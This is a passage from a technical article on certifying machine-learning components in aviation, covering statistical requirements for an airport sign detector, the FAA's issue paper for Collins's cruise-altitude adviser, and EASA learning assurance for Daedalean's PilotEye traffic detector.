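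The fault tree gives missed signs a budget of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Pai assumes an average flight of four hours, so this is $10^{-4}$ per hour, a tenth of the allowance for the whole failure condition. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, and halving the budget gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or one missed sign in 5,000. (Pai labels this figure "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. The arithmetic fits the second label, if the aircraft meets one sign on the way out and one on the way in.)

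The system has little time to find each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react. It needs another 20 metres to stop at the maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Detection has to begin at 85 metres at the latest, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a window of 12 images for this interval, so the network has to process about ten images a second.

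### From the window to a single image

Post-processing confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Pai treats the images as 12 independent tosses of the same biased coin, with probability $p$ of a miss each time. The binomial formula then gives the probability that the system misses the sign:

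$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Here $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are misses. With $p = 0.1$, the term for exactly seven misses is $792 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.9^5$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The remaining terms bring the total to $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ target. The total reaches the target when $p$ is about 0.124.

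So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would give a system that misses one sign in 20,000. The result depends heavily on how many hits the post-processing requires:

| Hits needed to confirm | Misses that lose the sign | Signs missed if $p = 0.1$ | Highest $p$ that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 or more | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.173 |
| 6 | 7 or more | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.124 |
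| 7 | 6 or more | $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.083 |

Pai gives 0.177 for the top row and 0.087 for the bottom row. Both values are slightly too high, and were apparently read off a graph. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 hits. By the binomial formula, a detector with those values would miss $4 \times 10^{-4}$ of signs, twice the target.

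Pai turns these results into written requirements. The network must miss at most 10% of the sign images in the test set, and its generalisation error must not exceed 0.124. Another requirement limits the share of misses in a window to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This limit is too strict if it applies to every window, because a network with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed it in about one window in nine.

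### The size of the test set

A network that misses 10% of the test images may have a higher miss rate in use, simply because the testers happened to pick easy images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two rates are likely to be. Suppose testers run a finished model on $\eta$ independent images drawn from the conditions of use. The probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than $\epsilon$ is then at most

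$$\delta = 2e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The gap between the required test result (0.1) and the highest tolerable true rate (0.124) is 0.024. Pai halves it as a safety margin, which gives a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.012$, and sets $\delta$ at $10^{-3}$. The test then needs $7.601 / 0.000288$ images, or 26,393 after rounding up. If the network misses 10% of them, the testers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. At that rate the binomial formula gives about $10^{-4}$ missed signs, half the target.

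Because the inequality holds for any distribution of images, it requires a large sample. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer images. With the same tolerance and confidence, it needs about 6,800. The tolerance affects the sample size more than the choice of formula does, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images needed.

Pai also suggests using the procedure to find the size of the training set, but in this form it works only for data that had no influence on the model. Training selects weights that do well on the training images, so a good score on those images is partly a result of that selection. A network could even memorise every training image, score perfectly on them and do no better than guessing on new ones.

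The union bound corrects for this by multiplying $\delta$ by the number of models that training could have produced. A network with a million 8-bit weights has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so the formula would require about 19 billion training images. The correction is much smaller for a test set. If developers compare 20 finished versions on it and keep the best, they need about 36,800 images instead of 26,393. The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for in learning assurance have the same problem when developers compute them from training data.

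### Correlated frames

The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that the network's errors on the 12 images are independent, like coin tosses. The 12 images come from about 1.2 seconds of video of the same sign, in the same light, through the same lens. If the network misses the sign in one frame because the paint has faded, it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

If the 12 answers were perfectly correlated, the network would miss the sign in either every image or none. With a miss rate of 0.1, the system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. It would do even worse if misses came only in groups of exactly seven. The same miss rate means 1.2 misses per window on average, so 17% of windows would fail. To guarantee the target however the misses cluster, the network would need a miss rate of about 0.00012 per image, about a thousandth of 0.124.

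Real frames lie somewhere in between, but even slight clustering of misses can push the system over the target. Suppose one sign in 100 is hard to see and the network misses it in 90% of frames, while it misses every other sign in about 9.2% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network passes the test. But the system will miss nearly every hard sign, which is about 1% of all signs, or 50 times the target.

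Making the target stricter also shows how much the result depends on the independence assumption. If the failure condition were hazardous instead of minor, and every figure in the chain shrank in proportion, the system could miss only $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of signs. The binomial formula would still permit a per-image miss rate of about 0.031. By this calculation, a detector that finds the sign in 97% of images would be good enough for a hazardous failure condition, which is hard to believe.

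Research on road vehicles gives good reasons to expect errors to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes clustering to hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which largely determine the chance of a detection and persist from one frame to the next. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a real driving test at 10 miles per hour in which a person partly blocked the camera's view of a stop sign. The detector's confidence was high at first, but its detections became inconsistent over time, and the result was unsafe.

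Clustering of missed detections also affects the risk of collision. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car with imperfect perception following another car. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

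*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety case template for road vehicles built around this problem. It describes an earlier template whose top claim is at most 89 crashes per million miles and whose bottom claim is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, with no argument connecting the two. The new template defines the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in a given driving situation and limits how often they may occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the stopped vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

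The template also splits the error rate by the conditions that affect perception, with a separate estimate of how often each condition occurs. For the airport signs, developers could measure the miss rate separately for clean, faded and partly hidden signs, so the average would no longer hide the one hard sign in 100. Frames within each group could still be correlated, so the binomial formula would be more accurate than before but still wrong.

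### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but Section 6 of the paper gives two main reasons for assuming independence anyway. First, the formula is used only to set the requirements. Testers must verify them with realistic, correlated data and may not reuse the binomial formula to show that the component meets its target. Second, random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. According to Pai, requirements derived from random behaviour therefore describe the tolerable worst case, and any network that meets them also meets the safety target "by construction".

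The second reason is unsound because clustered misses, like random ones, lie between perfect and hopeless performance, and at the same rate per image they can be hundreds of times worse for the system. The requirements were derived by assuming random misses, so they are guaranteed to meet the target only if that assumption is true.

The distinction between setting and verifying requirements is a better argument, and engineers normally do set a target with a simple model and then test the result under realistic conditions. But they divide a requirement into smaller ones so that meeting the smaller ones is enough to meet the original. That isn't true here, because the network with the hard signs satisfies the limit on its miss rate and still fails the target by a factor of 50.

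The method still works because Pai keeps the original requirement, at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ missed signs per taxi operation, as something to verify. Testers can check it directly by counting signs instead of images. By the $3/p$ rule, about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, with no missed alert, would support the target at 95% confidence (about 34,500 would at 99.9%). The frames within each encounter can be correlated to any degree, but the encounters must be independent, so passing the same sign every morning for a year would not count as 365 encounters.

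The direct test requires a lot of taxiing, but the image test may not require less. Its 26,393 images must also be independent. If nearby frames are so similar that each encounter yields only one useful image, testers need 26,393 encounters, or about 13,000 flights. Simulation could supply many of these encounters if it reproduces the hard signs realistically. The direct test is feasible only because the failure condition is minor. For a hazardous failure condition, with a target of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, it would take 150 million encounters.

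The permitted miss rate therefore works best as a design target. Developers can find out early and with little effort if a network misses 30% of sign images, which is clearly not good enough. A miss rate of 10% may or may not be good enough.

The assumption that the miss rate is the same for all 12 images causes less trouble. The sign gets larger as the aircraft approaches, and detectors are sensitive to distance, so the rate will probably fall during the window. If misses are independent and the average rate is the same, this variation would make seven or more misses slightly less likely. However, because the rate varies with distance, the test images must cover the same distances as the window. A test set full of close-up signs would make the measured miss rate too low.

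### False alarms

Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign, and assumes that nothing else in them could be mistaken for one by the network. A network that reported a sign in every image would never miss one, and would satisfy all ten requirements. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be", and plans to extend the method.

The extension will need its own share of the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ budget, which in the fault tree covers both kinds of malfunction by the ML component, false confirmations and missed signs. Pai allocates all of it to missed signs.

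False alarms also have many more chances to occur, because most of a taxi route has no sign in view. Suppose an aircraft taxis for ten minutes without passing a sign, and the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images, with errors independent between images. Ten images a second makes 6,000 images, or 500 separate windows. The chance of a false alarm is then about 0.6%, nearly 30 times the whole budget. If the developers lower the threshold from 6 hits to 5 to allow a weaker network, the chance rises to about 9%. Pai's choice of 6 is based only on missed signs, so a full analysis might well lead to a different threshold.

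### NASA's catalogue of evidence

Even a well-founded miss rate would be a small part of what an applicant has to submit. Agogino and colleagues, a NASA group that included Pai, listed the minimum evidence they consider necessary for a learned component and matched it to the stages of development, as a first outline of a certification process. Their list covers only networks that stop learning before use. The sign detector examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from NASA.

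| Kind of evidence | Example for the sign detector | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Ranges for light, visibility, distance and taxiing speed, with a check that nothing relevant is missing | Before data collection |
| Requirements | At most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ missed signs per taxi operation, and the limits derived from it | Before data collection |
| Data | Records showing that the images cover those ranges and that the labels are correct | Data collection and preparation |
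| Performance | Miss rate on the test set, with the reasoning that connects it to the safety target | During training, after training and after conversion for the aircraft's computer |
| Architecture | A filter that rejects images too dark for the network | Design of the model and the component, with monitors also active in operation |
| Verification | Reviews, tests and proofs for each of the items above | Every stage |

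The evidence on operating context includes a classification of possible inputs. Nominal inputs are ordinary ones. Edge cases lie at the limit of one condition, and corner cases lie at the limits of several, such as a sign at 85 metres in the poorest permitted light. Outliers fall outside the ODD. For each class, engineers can then consider what the component would do and how that could contribute to a hazard, and decide whether to collect more data, restrict use or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system.

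Agogino and colleagues want evidence that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They also discuss balance, which can conflict with representativeness. If one taxiway image in 500 contains a No Entry sign, a network trained on a representative set could be 99.8% accurate without ever reporting a sign. Developers may therefore train it on roughly equal numbers of images with and without signs. That set is biased by definition, and the overall error rate measured on it would not match the rate in operation.

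Pai's derivation belongs under performance, where the applicant has to show that each metric suits the problem, follows from the component and wider system requirements, takes the component's architecture into account and preserves the intent of the original requirement. The binomial method meets the first three conditions reasonably well, at least for missed signs. It is weaker at preserving intent, because a network can meet the limit per image and still miss too many signs. Video also makes it harder to keep the test data independent of the training data, since developers who split the frames at random will put near-identical images in both sets.

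Some of the tools in the catalogue could help with correlated frames. The authors note that runtime monitors may have to check behaviour over a sequence of inputs, so a monitor could check for a sign that appears, vanishes and comes back. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search a simulation for conditions that make the system fail. For the sign detector, it might find a combination of low sun and a dirty lens that hides a sign for the whole window, but it would not measure how often that combination occurs.

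Agogino and colleagues also accept that sample testing may be enough to validate an integrated system statistically when the failure condition is not severe. This supports the direct test of 15,000 sign encounters. They add that random tests are insufficient when the component may already be well trained, so testers should also look for extreme cases.

The catalogue does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given severity and leaves that question to a later revision. It also says that the reasons why each item supports safety are mostly implicit and still need to be written down. Nobody had yet applied all of the suggestions to a single system when the report came out in 2024. The report recommends starting with a real aircraft system of low criticality. An alert that backs up an attentive pilot would be a reasonable candidate.

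## The FAA's case-by-case agreement on a cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how Collins may show that the small neural network in its Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function complies with the rules. The network calculates a cruising altitude to suggest to the pilot. RCL is a real aircraft system of low criticality, which is the kind NASA's catalogue recommends starting with.

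### The function and its grade

Airbus, quoted by the United Nations civil aviation agency (ICAO, 2025), defines the optimum flight level as the one that gives the greatest distance per unit of fuel at a given weight. It depends on the aircraft type, the wind, the weather and the cost index, which weighs the cost of time against the cost of fuel. The optimum level generally rises during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Conventional software can calculate it, but the algorithm needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact network instead.

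The company deliberately picked an easy function. As Evans (2025) reported in *Certifying the Future*, Kyle Ford of Collins told a business aviation convention that RCL was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. The pilot sees the suggestion and decides whether to follow it. A poor suggestion will usually just waste fuel, which is why the function has a development assurance level of D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network had to meet that level in full, and the requirements were not relaxed because it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

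### From a white paper to an issue paper

The FAA had no published means of compliance for neural networks, so Collins used the issue paper process, in which the FAA and the applicant settle an open question in writing.

Collins began by submitting a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and ODD. It explained how the company had collected and curated the data and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also gave test results to show that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, as well as the criteria for the advisory function.

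These contents resemble a list that Cofer, also of Collins, had presented in 2023. For a level D approval, Cofer suggested adding the ODD, the training data, the verification data and the basic architecture to the usual black-box tests. The description of the architecture could be a single line, such as "3-layer feed-forward neural network with tanh activation functions, trained with PyTorch".

The FAA then assessed the white paper within the existing certification framework and negotiated with Collins how the new kinds of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. Ford said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year. They recorded the result in an approved issue paper (special project number SP06883WI-Q), which applies to several technical standard orders (TSOs).

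A TSO is a minimum performance standard for a type of equipment. A manufacturer with an authorisation under a TSO may produce the equipment, but installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval. The issue paper comes before both the authorisation and the installation approval. It sets out the evidence the FAA will accept from Collins but does not approve a product. No equipment approval under it appears to have been announced by December 2026, so Ford's remark that "we proved it could be done" is best read as referring to the agreement.

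Bezzecchi and colleagues name the kinds of evidence but give no error rates, dataset sizes or pass marks, so another company can learn roughly what to submit but not how good the results have to be. Case-by-case agreements generally have this weakness, and Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI.

Congress is considering a similar remedy for electric air taxis and other advanced air mobility aircraft. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the FAA publish a plan for improving issue papers and turning their recurring subjects into stable policy. A Senate committee passed an amended version of the companion bill on 22 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026).

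### The reasoning in the FAA's roadmap

The FAA chose to work case by case. Trung Pham, its chief scientific adviser on AI, called this method "bottom-up" in a 2023 presentation, *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, meaning that it starts with specific applications and generalises later. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that applications differ so much, and experience with them is so limited, that a single guideline on evidence for all of them might not be feasible.

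The roadmap separates "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system stays fixed in operation. Its designer may collect data in service and train a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance before use. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify every version, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a lower-priority research topic. RCL is a learned system because Collins trains the network offline and then freezes it.

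The FAA also encourages companies to progress in small steps, starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, or with experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk. In 2024 it thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, given focused research.

For a learned system, the FAA divides the work into two steps. Engineers first treat the model as a mathematical function and show that the function is good enough. They then show that the software computes that function correctly. DO-178C covers only the second step, as Pham had pointed out.

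The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems, because they require only that a system perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But it lacks guidance on how to show that a learned system meets them. By the end of 2024, it planned to draft a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss in an issue paper. Position papers were due in early 2026, to turn the experience from several issue papers into stable policy for a particular use.

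There appears to be no second version of the roadmap. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, which could mean either that the FAA had finished these documents or that it had not yet put them out for comment. The FAA has meanwhile funded research on another route, the Overarching Properties, including a 2026 report by Paul, Prince and colleagues.

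### Six characteristics as requirements

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine how reliably a trained model can meet its operational requirements. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it expects applicants to write requirements based on them and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements. (The same interest in the finished product is behind the FAA's concern that the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, puts too much emphasis on the development process.)

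The requirements and evidence in the table are illustrative and come from neither Collins nor the FAA. They assume a network with four inputs (weight, air temperature, wind and cost index) and use the conventional algorithm as the reference.

| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Illustrative requirement | Illustrative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The altitude shall be within 200 feet of the reference for 99% of the modelling data | Comparison of the two altitudes for every example |
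| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Inside the ODD, the altitude shall never exceed the aircraft's ceiling; outside it, the display shall show no suggestion | Tests on both sides of every input limit and on a dense grid inside the ODD |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | In service, at most one suggestion in 1,000 shall differ from the reference by more than 1,000 feet | Comparison on conditions drawn at random from airline records that played no part in training |
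| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | The evidence shall support the limit on expected error with 99% confidence | About 4,600 independent conditions, none with a difference above 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight shall change the altitude by at most 300 feet | Pairs of runs 1% apart in weight, across the whole ODD |
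| Data completeness | How well the modelling data cover the valid input values | The data shall include an example in every cell of a grid that divides each input's range into 20 steps | A count of the examples in each of the 160,000 cells |

The figure of 4,600 comes from the same calculation as the $3/p$ rule, with 99% confidence instead of 95%: $\ln 100 / 0.001 \approx 4{,}600$. At a constant speed, the best altitude rises by roughly 200 feet for each 1% of weight the aircraft loses, so the sensitivity limit of 300 feet allows the correct response but rules out sudden jumps.

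Precision and expected error are easy to confuse because both compare the network's answers with the right ones. Pham's presentation explains the jargon term "uncertainty in learning" as the difference between the answers in the training data and the network's actual outputs, and calls this difference an error. That is clearer, but the difference on training data gives only the precision, since expected error requires new data.

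Confidence is loosely defined. It could also mean a score the network attaches to each answer, which would need a different requirement.

The definition of behaviour has a more serious gap, because it counts an output as unintended only if the input lies outside the ODD. The three-neuron network was well inside its ODD when it stayed silent 20 metres left of the centreline, so under the FAA's definition its silence would be intended behaviour with a large error. The developers would have to find the problem through one of the other characteristics, most likely data completeness, since the training data contained few deviations to the left.

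### Why RCL is easier than a camera

For RCL, the developers can search the whole ODD for such problems. The conventional algorithm gives the right answer for any input, so a test needs only computing time. A grid with 50 values for each of the four inputs has 6.25 million points. If the algorithm takes a tenth of a second per point, 100 processors can finish the grid in under two hours.

The small number of inputs matters as much as the algorithm does. If the network also used the wind at nine other altitudes, it would have 13 inputs, and the same grid would have about $10^{22}$ points. The developers would then have to test a random sample of those points, although they could still compute the right answer for each one.

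A network that processes camera images can share some of RCL's advantages. It can be advisory and low in criticality, like the airport sign alert. On small drones, the FAA thinks level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

Advisory status protects less against a missed detection than against a poor altitude suggestion. A pilot can check a suggested altitude against a performance table and has minutes to do it. But if a camera system fails to report another aircraft, the pilot has no suggestion to check.

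Only the condition that the correct answer can be computed clearly fails. No algorithm supplies that answer, so people have to label images or stage encounters. Jon Damush, the head of the avionics company uAvionix, told the same convention that Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 air-to-air encounters to train its optical detection algorithms. That is less than 0.3% of the number of points in the RCL grid. A simulator can produce images with known contents much more cheaply, but the applicant then has to show that they resemble real ones closely enough.

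Systems that process images also lack the adviser's short list of inputs. A black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible versions, or about $10^{120}$, so developers have to define data completeness by scene rather than by pixel. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, said that they must prove that the training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry of the operational domain, which Durand considers hard but manageable with rigour and documentation. However, a full grid of scenes is weaker evidence than a full grid of aircraft weights and temperatures, because two images taken in the same weather and light, and at the same distance, can still differ in ways that change a network's output.

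Sensitivity has the same problem. A 1% change in aircraft weight has a clear physical meaning, but an image can change slightly in countless ways, and a network may tolerate most of them and fail on one.

The roadmap names three uses of AI that the FAA wants to study: a faster way to solve equations, a monitor that recognises features in images, and a perception tool that interprets the surroundings. RCL is a precedent only for the equation solver, and only at level D. Ford argued that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. Pham similarly argued in a 2025 presentation, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, that verification of an item's requirements should not depend on how the developer built it. At level D, DO-178C largely works this way already, so Collins did not have to provide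 the evidence about a network's inner workings that higher levels require.

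## European learning assurance and a visual traffic detector

The FAA began with an altitude adviser because it was easy. EASA started earlier with a harder case, a network that interprets camera images, and worked with Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016. Daedalean's PilotEye, developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne, detects other traffic ahead of a small aeroplane and warns the pilot. It is meant to detect things that electronic traffic displays miss, such as birds, parachutes, and gliders without transponders. Daedalean wants PilotEye approved at development assurance level C.

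EASA and Daedalean collaborated on two research projects before anyone applied for a certificate. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied the traffic detector. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for choosing the detector: it could make flying safer, it is about as complex as future products will be, and aircraft with more autonomy will need something like it.

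Supporting the usual level C objective of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours. The two projects looked for a less direct argument, which EASA calls learning assurance.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance extends development assurance to errors in a data-driven learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the full definition, under which the component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and generalise and resist disturbances well enough.

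The phrase about a level of performance matters because a detector can miss 3% of gliders even if nobody made a mistake in collecting the data or training the network. Learning assurance allows for those misses, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests, checking each level of requirements with the tests at the same level. The first CoDANN project turned the V into a W. The first downward stroke ends in model training and the second in model implementation, where engineers convert the trained model into a program for the aircraft. Developers therefore verify the model twice, first in the training environment and then on the aircraft's computer.

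The table follows the stages that Cima and colleagues describe. The numbered objectives come from EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, and the evidence listed is illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence for a traffic detector | Assurance objective |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | The ODD, and requirements such as "detect a glider at 3 km" | Ordinary system development under ARP4754 |
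| Data management | Labelled images, with records of their origin and quality | DM-07 and DM-08: define what the data must be like, and verify that they are |
| Learning process management | Choice of metrics and candidate networks; list of training computers and software libraries | LM-03: identify the training environment |
| Model training | Log of every training run, with settings and validation results | Traceability from the model to its data and training run |
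| Learning process verification | Results on the test set, a list of failure cases and a generalisation bound | LM-02 and LM-05: suitable metrics, and tests on independent data; LM-04: quantified generalisation bounds |
| Model implementation | Record of every change made to fit the model onto the aircraft's computer | LM-06: show that the changes do not degrade the model's behaviour |
| Inference model verification and integration | Running time, memory use and accuracy on the aircraft's computer | Performance and robustness of the version that will fly |
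| Independent data and learning verification | Check that developers used the right data throughout and that the data match the requirements | Completeness and representativeness |
| Requirements verification | Tests of the whole system, including flights | Ordinary system development under ARP4754 |

A rough calculation illustrates the first two stages. If two aircraft 3 km apart fly straight at each other, each at 100 knots, they meet in 29 seconds. If each pixel of the camera covers 0.02 degrees, a glider with a 15-metre wingspan is about 14 pixels wide at that distance, and its fuselage is about one pixel high. A person labelling the image could easily overlook the glider. Developers can avoid this by flying a second aircraft with a GPS recorder and calculating its position in each image, but staged encounters cost far more than labelling ordinary footage.

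EASA prefers applicants to concentrate on showing that the finished, frozen model behaves well. It does not want them to rely heavily on the training environment. An applicant who claims credit for the training process has to qualify the tools, which is a lot of work for software libraries that change every few months.

That makes the test set especially important. Developers may not use it while they are still tuning the model, and Cima and colleagues correct a passage in the first CoDANN report that could suggest otherwise. Developers can compare several finished models on the test set, but only under careful control.

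### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if each condition appears in it about as often as in operation. Daedalean's approach was to divide the world into regions and collect footage in each. Bas Gouverneur, then its chief executive, said the company was flying an aeroplane and a helicopter across Europe and the United States, over terrain from deserts to mountains (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*). Before locking the trained network, Daedalean verified it on a separate dataset.

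Terrain is only one of the conditions the dataset must cover. If the ODD distinguishes five kinds of light, six of terrain, five of sky, eight types of object, six distances and five sectors of the camera's view, there are 36,000 combinations. Including the same number of images for each would make the dataset complete at this level of detail but not representative, because a hang-glider at dusk over snow would appear as often as a Cessna at noon over farmland.

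EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out how applicants could meet objectives like these. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis delivered the final report in May 2024. The consortium tried methods on three applications: speech transcription for air traffic control, damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

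The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of these factors, mostly because the tools were designed for other purposes. The results were "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing useful. The consortium still found the results encouraging overall and dismissed few methods outright.

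It advises assessing the data in two ways. The ODD determines what to collect beforehand, and the trained model's mistakes show afterwards where the data are thin. Engineers should certainly do both, but the second check can't reveal gaps that the training and test data share. If the developers never filmed a hang-glider at dusk, the test set doesn't contain one either, so testing can't show whether the model would miss it. The evidence for DM-07 and DM-08 therefore still depends on somebody judging that the ODD lists everything that matters.

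### Are generalisation bounds tight enough to use?

Objective LM-04 requires quantified generalisation bounds. Such a bound is the model's measured error rate plus some gap, and the true error rate is no higher than this with confidence $1-\delta$. If the measured rate is 4%, a gap of 2 percentage points gives a useful bound of 6%, but a gap of 300 points makes the bound worthless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

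The simplest bound that developers can compute from training data combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, as in the airport sign example. With $M$ possible models and $n$ independent examples, it gives

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $k$ weights of 8 bits each, $\ln M$ is about $5.5k$. The table uses 99.9% confidence.

| Network | Examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|
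| 1,000 weights | 1 million training examples | 5.3 percentage points |
| 10 million weights | 1 million training examples | 527 percentage points |
| Any size, already trained | 26,393 fresh test images | 1.2 percentage points |

This bound is pessimistic because it covers every combination of weights, including those that no sensible training run would reach. Researchers have devised many refinements. The first CoDANN project classified the kinds of bound. Cima and colleagues describe the project's treatment of learning assurance as theoretical. MLEAP then updated the classification and tried some of the bounds on aviation networks.

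The refinements were of limited help. The MLEAP consortium found that bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some confidence that test-set performance will persist. For deep networks, the computed bounds were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights were misleading because they worsened as generalisation improved.

Gouverneur has said that training PilotEye adjusts millions of parameters, so a bound computed from its training data is unlikely to support its approval. LM-04 can also be met with the generalisation bound in the last row of the table, which does not rely on training data or depend on the size of the network. This is probably the only practical way to get a useful number for an image-processing network.

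The bounds require test images that are independent draws from the conditions of use. Relying on them therefore depends on showing that the test images are representative, and MLEAP found no adequate tool for this. The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which gives each answer a range designed to contain the truth with a chosen frequency. Conformal prediction, too, normally assumes that new inputs resemble the data used to set it up.

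Tests can support the statistical claim without supporting the completeness claim. As a made-up example, suppose an aircraft without a transponder comes dangerously close once in 1,000 flight hours, and the safety assessment may take this rate into account. A limit of $10^{-5}$ missed warnings per hour then allows the detector to miss 1% of those encounters. By the $3/p$ rule, 300 independent encounters without a miss, a manageable number of test flights, would support the statistical claim at 95% confidence. But 300 encounters can cover less than 1% of the 36,000 combinations of conditions. The calculation is valid only if the encounters are a random sample of what pilots will meet, but test pilots tend to stage encounters in good weather.

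An average can also hide its worst cases, like the one hard airport sign in 100. The MLEAP consortium similarly says of its own target of 95% accuracy for damage detection that applicants have to ask how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed and whether the rest of the system can cope with them.

Cima and colleagues therefore supplement the network with conventional tracking software, which combines detections over time, and a runtime monitor, which checks for out-of-distribution inputs. The monitor is needed because a performance guarantee covers only images from the distribution it was measured on. Tracking, like the sign detector's post-processing, helps much less when misses cluster.

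### Robustness

EASA uses "robustness" for behaviour under adverse inputs, such as edge cases or deliberate attacks, and "stability" for behaviour under ordinary variation. ISO and IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for both, so a test report may need different labels for different readers.

Stability applies to the training algorithm as well as to the model. The algorithm is stable if Daedalean could remove a few flights from the training data, train again, and get a network that behaves much like the old one. The MLEAP consortium considers only statistical methods suitable for checking this, because the training algorithm is too large for formal proof. These methods involve retraining several times and comparing the results.

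Formal proofs are more useful for the trained model, although most cover only one image at a time. The exceptions are proofs for networks with very few inputs. The consortium recommends combining proofs with statistical tests. It considers field trials and benchmarks suitable on their own only for low-criticality applications.

Tests of PilotEye should cover dirt and weather. Gouverneur told Scerri that each camera keeps working effectively with insects or dust on the lens. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but performs worse as visibility drops. An authority would want a curve showing this decline, for example the detection rate at 10, 5 and 3 km of visibility, with the point where the ODD ends marked on it.

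### Carrying the evidence over to the aircraft

The evidence so far does not cover deploying the model on an aircraft. The second CoDANN project concentrated on how to do this without losing the performance guarantees. It examined model compression, the hardware that runs the network and, in an appendix published later, graphics processors.

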